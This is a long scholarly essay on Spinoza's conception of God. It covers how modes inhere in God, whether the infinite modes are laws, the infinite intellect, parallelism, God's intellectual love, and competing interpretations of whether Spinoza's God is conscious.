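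Other texts also suggest that modes are states of God and not only things he causes. In Letter 12, Spinoza describes some things as infinite "by virtue of the cause in which they inhere", which fits only the infinite modes in his system. In his unfinished Hebrew grammar, he compares modes to participles and attributes to adjectives. The word *sofer*, used as a participle, means a man who is counting now, and so signifies a mode, while as an adjective it means a scribe, whose job is to count, with no reference to time. A man's counting is a state he is in, not something separate that he produces. After talking with Spinoza in 1676, Leibniz reported "a strange metaphysics, full of paradoxes" in which creatures are only modes or accidents. He would hardly have called it strange if Spinoza had meant only that God causes everything.

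Melamed goes further and argues that we can attribute modes to God as properties. In the proof of E1p16, Spinoza compares the way things follow from God to the way an intellect infers a thing's properties from its definition. Melamed takes these properties to be what the scholastics called *propria*, qualities that follow necessarily from a thing's essence without being part of it. Spinoza's example in the *Emendation* is the circle. Its radii are all equal, but this property does not explain its essence. On this reading, Mount Rushmore is related to God roughly as the equality of the radii is related to the circle. Curley objects that a mountain is a thing, not a property. Melamed replies that the distinction is less secure than it looks. Hume and Russell both held that ordinary things are bundles of qualities.

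Melamed answers Bayle's charge of contradiction by arguing that God loves honey insofar as he is Napoleon and hates it insofar as he is Josephine. A contradiction would require God to do both in the same respect. Bayle also had a sharper version of the objection, that if God has no parts, then all of God must be Napoleon. Melamed replies that only the totality of bodies belongs to God as a whole. Napoleon's body is a part of that totality, which is an infinite mode and can have parts even though God cannot.

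Melamed accepts the conclusion about change, since Spinoza claims that "God, or all of God's attributes, are immutable" (E1p20c2), which leaves God's modes free to vary. He thinks the objection about evil would not have troubled Spinoza. We call a murderer evil because we compare him with a general idea of a human being and find him lacking, whereas God knows each thing as it is and makes no such comparisons. This answer deals with the murderer better than with the victim, whose pain doesn't depend on any comparison.

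Curley and Melamed may disagree less than they first appear to. Melamed reports that Curley, in later correspondence, was willing to accept that finite modes are God "in some sense or respect", provided that this did not make them parts of God. Melamed also denies that they are parts. But the texts favour Melamed on the meaning of "in God", and Curley admitted that his interpretation does not fit every passage equally well.

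### Infinite modes without laws

Meshelski also rejects the claim that the infinite modes are laws, which one could hold without accepting Curley's account of "in God". She thinks this claim reads into Spinoza a twentieth-century picture of the world as a set of facts, whereas for him a proposition can describe the world but cannot be part of it. She argues that the *immediate* infinite modes, which follow directly from an attribute, are the attributes themselves under another name, and that the *mediate* ones, which follow by way of another infinite mode, are totalities of finite modes.

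Meshelski bases her case for the immediate modes on Spinoza's proof of E1p21. He supposes that one example, God's idea in the attribute of thought, is finite. Something of the same kind would have to limit it, so there would be thought that did not constitute God's idea. But then the idea would not follow from the nature of thought as such, which contradicts the assumption that it does. Spinoza concludes that *whatever* follows directly from an attribute is infinite. Meshelski thinks he can generalise from the one example only if everything that follows directly from thought is identical with thought. She suggests that the dependence could still run one way, as it does between Superman and Clark Kent. We can derive Clark Kent from a definition of Superman as an alien who fights crime and disguises himself as a human, but we cannot derive Superman from a definition of Clark Kent as a reporter.

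This is ingenious, but the proof may not need it. Spinoza says that any example will do, much as a geometer draws one triangle to prove something about all of them. Meshelski's view also conflicts with the note to E1p29, which puts attributes in natura naturans and modes in natura naturata. If motion and rest just are extension, the same thing belongs to both. She concedes that every account of the infinite modes, including her own, has flaws.

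Her account of the mediate modes is stronger. Spinoza says that the human mind is part of God's infinite intellect (E2p11c), and that we can conceive the whole of nature as one individual (E2p13, in the note to Lemma 7). "The face of the whole universe" sounds like such an individual, which keeps its overall form while everything in it changes. Laws do not fit these descriptions, because a mind can obey a law or be an instance of one, but it cannot be part of one.

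Jonathan Bennett gives laws a central place without identifying God with them. Like Curley, he connects the infinite modes with laws of nature, but he treats bodies as features of a single extended field. A falling stone, on this view, is a continuous string of places and times with certain qualities. The laws describe how the qualities of one region depend on what happened nearby a moment earlier. They are general truths about the field, so there must be a field for them to describe.

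Melamed accepts the basic idea of the field picture but has two reservations. The picture explains how bodies can be states of a substance, but not how thoughts can be. It also identifies the extended substance with space, which seems to have regions as parts, and Spinoza's substance cannot have parts. Melamed would therefore apply the picture to an infinite mode of extension and leave the attribute undivided.

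### How much of the slogan is Spinoza's

The statement that God is the totality of natural laws fits Spinoza's denial that there is a lawgiver outside nature, that any law has exceptions, or that a purpose lies behind a falling stone. It also fits his claim in the *Treatise* that we know God better the more we understand of nature. But it fails as an account of what God *is*, because "totality" makes God a collection and "laws" leaves out the substance whose laws they are.

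Spinoza's definition of law supports this. In chapter 4 of the *Treatise*, he says that a law of natural necessity "follows necessarily from the very nature or definition of a thing". His examples are that a body striking a smaller one loses as much motion as it passes on, which follows from the nature of bodies, and that a person who remembers one thing at once remembers something similar, which follows from human nature. He adds that we apply the word "law" to natural things only figuratively, and that in the stricter sense a law is a rule of living that people prescribe for some end.

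Interpreters dispute how seriously to take this addition. Philip Waldner, in a chapter of Renz, Tropper and colleagues (2026), *Spinoza on the Human Perspective*, contrasts Jon Miller, who thinks one basic definition covers both kinds of law, with Curley, who thinks Spinoza prefers the definition about human rules. Waldner sides with Curley. If they are right, Curley's two views are hard to reconcile, because God would be something that Spinoza calls "law" only figuratively. Curley could answer that the necessity is literal even if the word "law" is not. But on Spinoza's definition that necessity comes from the nature of a thing, so this answer leads back to substance.

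The choice also affects what God can know. If modes are only God's effects, God produces ideas without having any. Melamed objects that such a God would be completely ignorant. Nobody knows something merely by causing an idea of it to exist elsewhere. Yet Spinoza repeatedly says that God thinks, understands and knows. If modes instead inhere in God, every idea, including every human thought, is a state of God.

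## In what sense Spinoza's God thinks

If modes inhere in God, then God thinks at least in the sense that people think and their thoughts are states of God. In Part 2 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza also argues that thinking belongs to God's essence and that God has a true idea of everything there is. But Spinoza's God never deliberates or plans, and Spinoza regards most of what believers say about God's mind as human psychology on a larger scale.

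### Two arguments that God thinks

The first argument begins with ordinary thoughts, each of which is a mode and so expresses God's nature in a particular way (E1p25c). We cannot understand any of them without the concept of thought, just as we cannot understand a stone without the concept of extension. God must therefore have the attribute of thought, which makes God "a thinking thing" (E2p1), the phrase Descartes had used for the human mind.

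This argument might seem to prove too much, since there are also round things in God, and roundness is not an attribute. Spinoza can answer that we understand roundness through extension, so it is only a way of being extended. But then the argument works only if thought is not a way of being something else. A materialist who takes thoughts to be motions in the brain could agree that they are all in God and still deny that thinking is part of God's essence. Spinoza needs the attribute barrier to rule this out.

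The scholium gives a second argument, which does not depend on anyone's actual thoughts. The more a thinking being can think, the more reality we conceive it as having. A being that can think infinitely many things in infinitely many ways is therefore infinite in its thinking. So we can conceive an infinite being by attending to thought alone, and Spinoza concludes that thought is one of God's attributes. The argument shows that thought qualifies as an attribute, but to show that something actually has it, Spinoza still needs his proof that a being with every attribute exists. Readers who reject that proof have to rely on the first argument.

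### The infinite intellect

God can form an idea of his own essence and of everything that follows from it. Whatever is in God's power exists (E1p35), so this idea exists (E2p3). Spinoza calls it the idea of God, or the infinite intellect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he does not seem to distinguish the two. Since everything follows from God's essence, the idea covers everything. Every idea is also true insofar as it is related to God (E2p32).

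So far this is the traditional doctrine that God knows everything. But Spinoza denies that God's intellect is identical with God's essence, as many theologians held. He argues that an intellect is a particular mode of thinking, different from others such as desire and love, rather than thought as such. It has to be conceived through the attribute of thought, so it belongs to natura naturata, whether it is finite or infinite (E1p31). Thinking is therefore essential to God, while having an intellect is a consequence of what God is. God must have an intellect, just as a circle must have equal radii, but neither property is part of the thing's essence. Spinoza says that intellect and will are related to God's nature just as motion and rest are (E1p32c2).

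It is hard to say what thinking is apart from any ideas, but the best clue is that Spinoza often describes it as a power. He says that God's power of thinking is equal to his power of acting (E2p7c), which suggests that the attribute of thought is the power and the infinite intellect is what it produces. God always exercises this power, since Spinoza recognises no merely potential intellect (E1p31s).

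For Spinoza a mind consists of ideas and has no separate faculties of intellect or will (E2p48). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this view to Hume's bundle theory of the mind. The infinite intellect therefore contains no observer who surveys its ideas. It would be an immensely complex idea rather than something that *has* ideas.

Ursula Renz, in *The Explainability of Experience* (2018), connects the idea of God with the thesis that everything real is intelligible. Spinoza seems to mean more by God's omniscience than the fact that everything *can* be understood. He defines an idea as a concept that a mind forms because it thinks, and he says he chose "concept" over "perception" because it expresses an activity (E2def3). In the scholium to E1p31, he describes intellect as the act of understanding. So the infinite intellect is actual understanding, whether or not there is anything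 it is like to have it.

### One order of ideas and things

Spinoza holds that ideas have the same order and connection as things (E2p7), a thesis known as parallelism. When the wind blew the stone off the roof, the gust caused the fall, and an earlier state of the weather caused the gust. In God's intellect, the idea of the gust likewise causes the idea of the fall, and the idea of the earlier weather causes the idea of the gust (E2p9). The physical events and the ideas don't act on each other.

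The proof is very short and appeals to the axiom that knowing an effect depends on knowing its cause (E1a4). This axiom is not enough. It implies that ideas depend on one another wherever their objects do, but it does not imply that everything has an idea, which comes from E2p3, or exclude extra connections among ideas that match nothing in the world. The scholium is more helpful, because Spinoza says there that a circle in nature and God's idea of that circle are one and the same thing, conceived under different attributes. If so, the order of ideas and the order of things cannot differ, because they are the same order.

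Parallelism also means that God's knowledge of bodies, though complete, does not cause them to exist. An architect's idea of a house comes before the house and helps bring it about. Spinoza denies that God's knowledge plays this role for things outside thought (E2p6c). Bodies follow from extension in the same way, and with the same necessity, as ideas follow from thought.

For Spinoza, God has infinitely many attributes, so the thing that is my mind and my body should also exist under attributes unknown to me. Tschirnhaus asked him why, in that case, I perceive it only as a body. In his reply (*Correspondence*, Letter 66), Spinoza agrees that the infinite intellect expresses each thing in infinitely many ways, but says that these ideas make up infinitely many minds, not one, because they have no connection with each other. This answer raises another difficulty. If thought contains a separate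 idea for each thing under every other attribute, it seems to contain far more than extension does, although the attributes were supposed to be equal.

### The worm in the blood

In *Letter 32*, written in November 1665, Spinoza explains to Henry Oldenburg how he thinks the parts of nature fit together. He asks Oldenburg to imagine a tiny worm living in the blood. The worm can see the particles of lymph and chyle (a milky fluid that carries digested fat) and work out what happens when they collide. It would treat each particle as a separate whole, because it could not know how the overall nature of the blood compels the particles to adjust to one another. Spinoza says that we live in our part of the universe as the worm lives in the blood.

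If nothing existed outside the blood, its state would depend only on its own particles and we would have to count it as a whole. But the blood and other bodies act on each other, so it is also part of something larger. Spinoza says the same is true of every body, and that a human body is therefore part of nature.

Spinoza then extends this to the mind. He holds that nature also has an infinite power of thinking, which contains the whole of nature "objectively", meaning as something represented. The human mind is this same power considered as finite and perceiving only the human body rather than all of nature, so it is part of an infinite intellect. The worm example shows only how bodies can be parts, so it does not support this step by itself. Spinoza supports it with the claim that thought follows the same order as its objects, which he tells Oldenburg would take too long to demonstrate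 in a letter.

According to the *Ethics*, when we say that a human mind perceives something, we mean that God, considered as making up the essence of that mind rather than as infinite, has an idea of it (E2p11c). The mind is therefore part of God's intellect, but not part of God, who has no parts. If God has the idea only together with the idea of another thing, the mind perceives its object partially, or in Spinoza's term "inadequately".

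This lets Spinoza explain how people can be wrong although all their ideas are God's. In his example, Paul has an idea of Peter that reflects the state of Paul's body more than Peter's nature. If Peter dies, Paul may go on regarding him as present. Spinoza says the idea itself contains no error, and Paul is mistaken only because he lacks another idea that would exclude Peter's existence (E2p17s). God has both ideas, so Paul's false belief is in God without God believing anything false.

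God has an idea of every body, not just of human bodies, so Spinoza concludes that all individual things are "animate" in different degrees (E2p13s).

### What Spinoza takes away

Spinoza first denies that God has free will. Will is a mode of thinking, as intellect is, and every particular volition needs a cause, which needs a cause in turn. Even an infinite will would depend on God's nature for its existence and its acts, so no will can be a free cause (E1p32). God is free only in the sense that nothing outside him compels him. Spinoza defends this sense of the word in a letter to Hugo Boxel (Letter 56) by noting that everyone agrees God knows himself both freely and necessarily. The example shows that freedom and necessity are compatible in at least one case, but a traditional theologian can treat self-knowledge as a special case and still hold that God chose what to create.

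Spinoza has a separate argument for that conclusion (E1p33s2). His opponents say that God's intellect, will and essence are identical. If God could have decreed a different world, he could have had a different will, and so a different essence, which they regard as absurd.

In the appendix to Part 1, Spinoza argues that God does not act for a purpose. If God did, he would want something he lacks, and a perfect being lacks nothing. Spinoza thinks people believe in divine purposes because they themselves act to get what is useful to them, and they find many useful things they did not make, such as teeth for chewing and the sun for light. They infer that someone like themselves must have provided these things for human use.

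One could reply that a rich man can give money away without lacking anything himself. Spinoza answers in the note to E1p33 that if God acts to promote the good, then the good is a target outside God, and God becomes subject to fate. He even says that the opposite view, that everything depends on God's arbitrary will, is closer to the truth. A theologian who identifies the good with God's own nature avoids this objection, but then it is less clear what aiming at the good adds to acting from that nature.

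Spinoza also argues that God has no passions (E5p17). A passion is a confused idea, and no idea is confused in so far as it is related to God. Joy and sadness are also passages to greater or lesser perfection, and God's perfection cannot change. Strictly speaking, then, God neither loves nor hates anyone. Someone who loves God and wants God to love him back is wishing that God were not God (E5p19). The qualification "in so far as it is related to God" limits E5p17 to God considered as infinite. If Paul learns of Peter's death and grieves, his grief is still a state of God considered as Paul's mind.

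The denial that God has an intellect like ours is harder to interpret. In the scholium to E1p17, Spinoza considers what would follow if intellect did belong to God's essence. Our intellects come after the things they understand or exist at the same time, but God's would come before all things and cause their essence and existence, including those of our intellects. A cause, he argues, differs from its effect in exactly what the effect gets from it. So God's intellect and ours would have only the name in common, like the constellation called the Dog and a dog that barks.

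If this passage states Spinoza's own view, it contradicts the claim that our minds are parts of God's intellect, since a part of an intellect must have something in common with the rest of it. Marrama, introducing a translation of a 1950 article by Alexandre Koyré, reports that almost all scholars before Koyré had read the passage as Spinoza's own view. Koyré took it as a *reductio*, an argument that rejects a view by drawing out its absurd consequences. Spinoza introduces the passage by promising to show that intellect does not belong to God's nature, and it begins with "if".

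One of Spinoza's letters counts against Koyré's reading. In 1675 Tschirnhaus objected, through their friend Schuller, that if God's intellect differs completely from ours, it cannot be the cause of ours, since things with nothing in common cannot be cause and effect (E1p3). Spinoza replied in Letter 64 that he saw no difficulty, because most individual things differ from their causes in both essence and existence. He could have said that he never accepted that God's intellect differs so completely from ours. But Koyré's reading is still the better one, because it makes the *Ethics* consistent and the letter gives only a brief reply to one of four questions. Spinoza is rejecting an intellect that understands possible worlds before creating one. He does accept an infinite intellect, which differs from ours in being complete.

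Spinoza gives a more general argument in his 1674 letters to Hugo Boxel. The two men were discussing ghosts, and Hübner and Steinberg (2025) report in *Boxel, Hugo (1607?–1680?)* that many have thought the exchange one of the oddest in Spinoza's correspondence. Boxel complained that he did not know what sort of God Spinoza had if that God does not see, hear, attend or will, even "eminently" (in some higher form). Spinoza answered that a triangle, if it could speak, would say that God is eminently triangular, and a circle would say that God is eminently circular.

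The triangle's mistake is to ascribe to God its own particular way of being extended. If it said only that God is *extended*, Spinoza would agree. Thinking corresponds to extension in this comparison, while seeing and willing correspond to being triangular, so Spinoza, a thinking being, can say that God thinks without making the triangle's mistake. In his short entry *God*, Melamed makes the related point that the attributes we know are the basic kinds of existence, not the qualities of a perfect person, and that philosophers who start from finite things end up with a God who is merely an improved human being.

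### God's love of himself

Near the end of the *Ethics*, Spinoza appears to take some of this back. Eighteen propositions after denying that God loves anyone, he writes that God "loves himself with an infinite intellectual love" (E5p35). Our intellectual love of God is part of that love (E5p36), so God, in so far as he loves himself, also loves human beings (E5p36c).

Three questions from Melamed's *The Enigma of Amor Dei Intellectualis* show the difficulty. How can God love anything if he has no passions? How can he love himself if Spinoza defines love as joy accompanied by the idea of an *external* cause, and nothing is external to God? And how can God's love for us be the same as our love for God if they have different subjects and objects?

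One could reconcile God's intellectual love with E5p17 by saying that this love is not a passion, because it comes from understanding and not from confusion. But E5p17 also rules out any joy that consists in becoming more perfect, so Spinoza has to change what he means by joy. If joy is a passage to greater perfection, he says, then blessedness must consist in having perfection itself (E5p33s). He later writes of God's joy "if we may still use that term" (E5p36s).

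Spinoza also drops the word "external" from his definition of love, so intellectual love is joy accompanied by the idea of God as its cause (E5p32c). God causes himself and has an idea of himself, so he meets this condition. Our love of God can be God's love of himself in the same way that our ideas can be God's. When a person loves God in this way, God loves himself, considered as that person's mind.

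These changes remove the contradiction, but they leave little of what we normally call love. The proof of E5p35 depends on the statement that God's nature *gaudet*, "rejoices in" or "enjoys", infinite perfection. *How Speak of Eternity* treats it as a good place to start considering the oddness of Part 5. A person can enjoy good health just by having it, without taking pleasure in it. If *gaudet* means only that God has infinite perfection, Spinoza has not shown that there is joy in God. If it means that God rejoices, he is assuming what he needs to prove. Given his own comparison of the two dogs, he then has to explain why God's love has more in common with ours than the name.

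### All truths, or all thoughts

Gullan-Whur, in *A Perspective on the Mind-Body Problem* (1996), argues that Spinoza conflates two ideas of God's mind. In the traditional one, God's mind contains all truths and nothing else. Spinoza turns it into the mind of the whole of nature, which has to include every thought anyone has. He then treats our thoughts as fragments of God's true ideas, so each one must be a judgement and represent a state of the thinker's body. Gullan-Whur objects that many of our thoughts do not seem to be like this, because we usually think about things other than our own bodies, and some mental states do not represent anything beyond themselves.

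Part of this can be answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for Spinoza, we can think about more than our own bodies. He claims that the particular body a mind represents makes it the mind it is, and that it represents other things through that body. Gullan-Whur herself mentions the more sympathetic readings of Henry Allison and Genevieve Lloyd, who think the step from God's mind to ours may be legitimate if we treat the mind at every stage as the idea of a body. A human mind can then do more than a stone's because a human body is more complex. The case of Peter and Paul shows how a collection of truths could include false beliefs as incomplete pieces.

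That case works because Paul's error consists in something missing. It is less clear what could be added to a wish, or to idle wondering, to turn it into knowledge. Spinoza's wording also wavers, as Gullan-Whur describes. In E2p11c, the whole human mind, including its confusions, is part of God's infinite intellect. In the scholium to E5p40, our minds together make up that intellect only "in so far as" they understand. Spinoza needs the first version if everything mental is to be in God, but the second fits better with an intellect that contains only knowledge.

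## Whether Spinoza's God is conscious

Spinoza believes that a stone has a mind. He holds that a human mind is God's idea of a human body, and since God has an idea of every body, all individuals are animate to some degree (E2p13s). He does not say which of these minds are conscious or whether God is. The *Ethics* uses the word "conscious" only of people and their minds. Scholars have used these passages to attribute several theories of consciousness to him, and most of these theories imply some answer about God when applied to the infinite intellect.

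### The stone and the pancreas

Panpsychism is the view that mind or experience is fundamental and present throughout nature. Lin points out in *Spinoza's Panpsychism* that Spinoza's version is unusually strong because it gives every star, plant and bodily organ its own mind. This creates two difficulties, which Oliver Istvan Toth, in a chapter of the volume by Renz and colleagues, reports that scholars call the "pan problem", after the frying pan, and the "pancreas problem".

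Descartes thought that intelligent behaviour was our evidence for minds, and a frying pan or a stone does nothing intelligent. Lin answers for Spinoza that a stone's mind does almost nothing. If you clap your hands near a stone, it responds only to the total energy of the sound, while a human body also responds to its frequency and amplitude, so the stone's state carries very little information about what caused it. A mind perceives outside things through the state of its body, so the stone's mind perceives very little.

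The pancreas is a problem because Spinoza says that the mind perceives whatever happens in its body (E2p12), yet your pancreas is probably making insulin now and you are not aware of it. Noorloos (2022), in *Mind-Body Parallelism and Spinoza's Philosophy of Mind*, reports a partial answer from Don Garrett, who takes "in" to mean inherence rather than location. On this reading, the mind perceives changes in the state of the body as a whole, not everything that happens inside it. Marrama (2017), in *Consciousness, ideas of ideas and animation in Spinoza's Ethics*, similarly suggests that only what contributes to the body's current activity counts. If a trace of a past event in your brain has no effect on what you are doing, your mind need not contain an idea of that trace. This works for inactive memories but less well for insulin, which affects the whole body all day.

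Roelofs, in *Consciousness in Spinoza*, objects to the view that the stone and the pancreas have unconscious minds. If most of Spinoza's minds are not conscious, Roelofs argues, it is unclear what makes them minds, and Spinoza's panpsychism becomes trivial. Spinoza also means less by "mind" than we might expect. Lin says that Spinoza is deflating minds rather than inflating ideas, since a mind is only a complex idea made up of simpler ones. That makes it easier to accept that your mind has other minds as parts and is itself part of God's intellect.

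### Ideas of ideas

Many interpreters look for consciousness in Spinoza's ideas of ideas. God has an idea of everything, so he also has ideas of ideas, including an idea of each human mind (E2p20). Spinoza says that this idea and the mind are the same thing, conceived under the same attribute, and that anyone who knows something thereby knows that he knows it (E2p21s). Nadler (2008), in *Spinoza and Consciousness*, compares this to the French theologian Antoine Arnauld's distinction between virtual and express reflection. When you think about a square, you are also aware of thinking about it, and Arnauld called this awareness virtual reflection. Express reflection is a second thought about the first, as when you wonder why you are thinking about squares. Spinoza's ideas of ideas are closer to virtual reflection.

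This reading has the best textual support. Spinoza's proof that the mind is conscious of its striving to stay in existence (E3p9) cites the propositions on ideas of ideas. He cites them again when he argues that knowledge of good and evil is nothing but joy or sadness in so far as we are conscious of it (E4p8).

But the reading makes too many things conscious. The proof of E2p20 depends only on God's having an idea of every mode of thought, and Marrama notes that Spinoza himself calls it universal (E2p43d). So there is an idea of a stone's mind, and of your idea of your pancreas. Curley argued in *Spinoza's Metaphysics* that Spinoza proves that there are ideas of ideas only in the case of human minds, which would leave stones without consciousness, but he gave up this argument after Margaret Wilson criticised it. Ideas of ideas also do not come in degrees, and Nadler doubts that Spinoza could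 want to say that a tree is as conscious as a human being. Jonathan Bennett called the result "absurdly excessive".

On this reading, God is clearly conscious. The idea of your mind is in God, and because the infinite intellect is itself a mode of thought, God has an idea of that too. So God knows everything and knows that he knows it. But it does not follow that any of this knowledge feels like anything. Block's imagined blindsight patient, for example, knows what is there without seeing it, and he could also know that he knows.

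### Complexity and power

Nadler thinks that people have looked for Spinoza's account of consciousness in the wrong place. He finds it in two scholia. In E2p13s, Spinoza says that the more things a body can do or undergo at once, the more its mind can perceive at once. In E5p39s, he says that an infant, whose body can do very little, has a mind that is conscious of almost nothing of itself, God or things, while someone with a very capable body has a mind that is very conscious of all three. According to Nadler, a body's capabilities depend on how many kinds of parts it has and how many ways these parts move in relation to one another, and consciousness is the corresponding complexity in the mind. To be conscious of an apple is to perceive both the apple and your own perceiving of it at once. Since complexity comes in degrees, a tree can be less conscious than a person, and a stone less than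 a tree.

Nadler claims that consciousness just is complexity among ideas. He does not claim that a complex brain causes it, which the attribute barrier would forbid. He admits that one could still ask how relations among ideas amount to an experience, and suggests that Spinoza would call the question misconceived, but that reply is hard to accept. Noorloos points out that seeing red and seeing green may be equally complex, yet they feel different. Marrama adds that on this theory no mind could be conscious of a very simple idea by itself.

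This can be applied to God because Spinoza says that the whole of nature is one individual (E2p13, in the note to Lemma 7). Its body contains all others, so no body could be more complex, and its mind, the infinite intellect, should be the most conscious mind there is. But Nadler also mentions flexibility and responsiveness, and Spinoza mentions being acted on in many ways at once. Nothing can act on the whole of nature from outside, so only its inner complexity supports the claim that its mind is conscious. And the infinite intellect is a mode, so even if it is conscious, God would be conscious as natura naturata, not as substance.

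Garrett takes the same two scholia to be about power, and identifies a mind's degree of consciousness with its power of thinking. Nadler replies that the passages show only that consciousness and this power increase together. A poison ivy rash gets itchier as it gets redder, but redness is not itchiness. Marrama raises a more damaging objection: Spinoza treats sadness as a fall in the mind's power, so Garrett has trouble explaining how we can be conscious of pain at all. A bad toothache makes it hard to think, but it doesn't make us less conscious of the pain.

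Michael Della Rocca instead holds that a mind's consciousness depends on its independence from outside causes, and so on how adequate its ideas are. All of God's ideas are adequate, so this would make God fully conscious. But Spinoza says the mind is conscious of its striving both insofar as it has clear ideas and insofar as it has confused ones (E3p9), and Marrama takes this to count against Della Rocca.

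Lin also links consciousness to power. On his account, an idea is conscious to the degree that it shapes what the mind goes on to think. Ideas about your pancreas hardly affect your other thoughts, so you are only very dimly aware of it. Lin compares this to access consciousness and finds the account less convincing for phenomenal consciousness.

Lin also says that the infinite intellect is the mind of all finite bodies taken together. It has more power of thinking than any other mind, but it may not be the most conscious, because Lin measures how conscious an idea is by its effect on the rest of the mind that has it. A toothache can take over your thoughts for an evening and still make almost no difference to the infinite intellect. Michael LeBuffe, whom Marrama quotes, asked what would stop a powerful mind from having ideas that are all less conscious than those of a weaker mind. God might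 be such a mind, only very faintly aware of each finite thing.

### Joy and sadness

Eugene Marshall connects consciousness more closely with feeling. As Noorloos describes his view, an idea is conscious when it is involved in the mind's striving to persevere in existence. The appendix to Part 1 gives this some support. Spinoza says there that people call an object beautiful when the motion it causes in their nerves is good for their health, and he explains pleasant smells, tastes and sounds in much the same way. Noorloos thinks Marshall comes closer than Nadler or Garrett to explaining what experiences are like, because red things and yellow things affect the body differently. Marrama, who takes Marshall to mean that only joys, sadnesses and the like are conscious, finds this too narrow. A person in a dark room can be aware of turning his head left and then right without any joy or sadness.

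This reading implies more clearly than the others that God, considered as infinite, would have no conscious ideas. God's power cannot rise or fall, which is why Spinoza denies that God has passions (E5p17), and a being that exists necessarily has nothing to strive against. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to count the joy that Spinoza attributes to God in Part 5 as a feeling, but that joy involves no change and may not be one.

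### Consciousness as a kind of knowledge

Marrama returns to the ideas of ideas but uses them differently. He sorts the passages in which Spinoza uses the word "conscious" into three groups by what Spinoza is trying to explain. The first group explains why people believe in free will, the second concerns our awareness of our own desires, and the third, from Part 5, mostly concerns the mind's knowledge of itself as something eternal. Marrama argues that in all three, consciousness is the knowledge a mind has of itself considered apart from its body. On his reading, Spinoza did not intend the concept to separate conscious minds from unconscious ones, and consciousness has no degrees. When Spinoza says that a capable adult is more conscious of himself, God and things than an infant is, he means that the adult knows more, not that the adult's experience is more intense.

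This makes better sense of the infant than Nadler or Garrett can, but it leaves the stone fully conscious of its few confused ideas. Marrama accepts that, and cites Letter 58, in which Spinoza asks his reader to imagine a moving stone that thinks and knows it is striving to keep moving. Spinoza says the stone would believe it was moving freely, and that human beings make the same mistake. The letter shows that Spinoza could imagine a conscious stone, but a thought experiment is weak evidence that he believed in one. Marrama himself calls the theory "barely palatable" outside its original context.

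Marrama would extend consciousness to any body whose parts keep a structure while acting together. In the note to Lemma 7, Spinoza describes the whole of nature as such a body. God would then be conscious of his own intellect in the same sense that a person or a stone is conscious, differing only in how much he is conscious of.

Toth also takes consciousness to be a kind of knowledge. In *The idea of the idea, consciousness, and human experience in Spinoza’s Ethics* (2026), he argues that Spinoza had a theory of consciousness, contrary to Daniel Garber's conclusion in *Spinoza’s Non‐Theory of Non‐Consciousness*. Toth agrees with Garber that Spinoza never uses the word "conscious" to describe what experience is like, but points out that Spinoza contrasts being conscious with being ignorant. When Spinoza says that the wise man is more conscious than the ignorant man (E5p42s), he can hardly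 mean that ignorant people have duller sensations. Toth concludes that the word refers to access, our ability to use an idea's content in reasoning.

He then explains how ideas of ideas could provide this access. Spinoza calls the idea of an idea "the form of the idea" (E2p21s). Descartes had defined an idea as the form of a thought, and said that perceiving this form makes us aware of the thought. Toth uses this parallel to argue that the idea of an idea determines what the first idea represents for us. When you look at a cup of coffee, your body changes, and your first idea is an idea of that change. Through the idea of that idea, you take the first idea to represent something outside you, the cup. If someone tells you that the cup is a plastic fake, the first idea stays the same, but you now take it to represent a piece of plastic. This account of perception is attractive, but every idea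 has an idea of it, so something else has to explain why changes in your pancreas never appear to you as anything.

Toth says that in God's mind, the first idea represents the change in your body, not the cup. Since nothing is outside God, there is no external thing he could take the idea to represent. One could infer that God is not conscious in this sense, or treat God as the limiting case, in which an idea always represents what the mind takes it to represent. God would then have access to everything, which is not the same as experiencing it.

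### No theory at all

Other scholars think Spinoza has no theory of consciousness. Wilson denied that Spinoza could rationally distinguish conscious minds from unconscious ones. Bennett wrote that Spinoza urgently needs a theory of awareness and that the *Ethics* does not contain one. Miller (2007), in *The status of consciousness in Spinoza's concept of mind*, agrees that the system needed one, but adds that most philosophers of the period also lacked well-developed views on the subject. LeBuffe thinks the problem is so severe that it leads readers to see a theory in remarks that do not contain one.

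Noorloos replies that Spinoza could have thought about consciousness without having a settled word for it. The Latin *conscientia* still sometimes meant "conscience", and in E2a4 Spinoza writes that we "feel" a certain body to be affected in many ways. This is a fair point about the word, but the sceptics seem to be right about experience, because Spinoza explains what makes an idea true, adequate or powerful but never what makes one felt. If so, he left open whether God has experiences, and his silence is not evidence either way.

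These scholars write mostly about people and stones, so the answers for God in this table are inferences from their readings of Spinoza. Lin does say that the infinite intellect is a mind, and Toth does contrast God's idea of a bodily change with ours.

| Reading | What consciousness is | Is God conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas of ideas | Having an idea of one's idea | Yes, of everything |
| Complexity | Complexity among the ideas in a mind | Yes, more than any other mind, if inner complexity is enough |
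| Power | Power of thinking | Yes overall, but perhaps only faintly of each finite thing |
| Adequacy | Independence of outside causes | Yes, fully |
| Affectivity | Involvement in the mind's striving | No, considered as infinite |
| Self-knowledge | Knowledge of the mind apart from the body | Yes, of his own intellect |
| Taking ideas to represent outside things | Access to what an idea represents | No, or only as a limiting case |
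| No theory | Spinoza does not say | Open |

### God as the only one who feels

Roelofs, by contrast, asks directly what it is like to be God. *Consciousness in Spinoza* connects Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness with Spinoza's distinction between substance and mode. Suppose that "substance" means, among other things, a subject of phenomenal consciousness. Since there is only one substance, only God has experiences in the strict sense, and each existing thing corresponds to one of those experiences. In some places, these experiences interact in a lasting system where some can guide others. Such a system is an animal's brain when considered physically and its mind when considered mentally. On this view, human beings are subjects only of access consciousness. Roelofs suggests that we may be like the personas of someone with multiple personality disorder.

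If experience is distinct from access, your failure to notice any experience in your pancreas shows only that such experience is not available to the system that talks and plans as you. A stone would have experience with hardly any access. Block recognised that once we separate the two, we may have no way to tell how far experience extends, and he discussed this problem under the heading "Panpsychic Disaster". Roelofs observes that it is not a disaster for Spinoza.

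Whether a state is accessible also depends on which whole we are considering. In Roelofs's example, a thought in a philosopher's brain can guide everything she does but is not available to her department if nobody there listens to her ideas. But if a state is an experience, it remains one in any larger whole it belongs to. Roelofs finds the same contrast in Spinoza, for whom a substance is in itself, while the same mode can be a human mind when considered on its own and an idea in God's mind when considered in a wider context.

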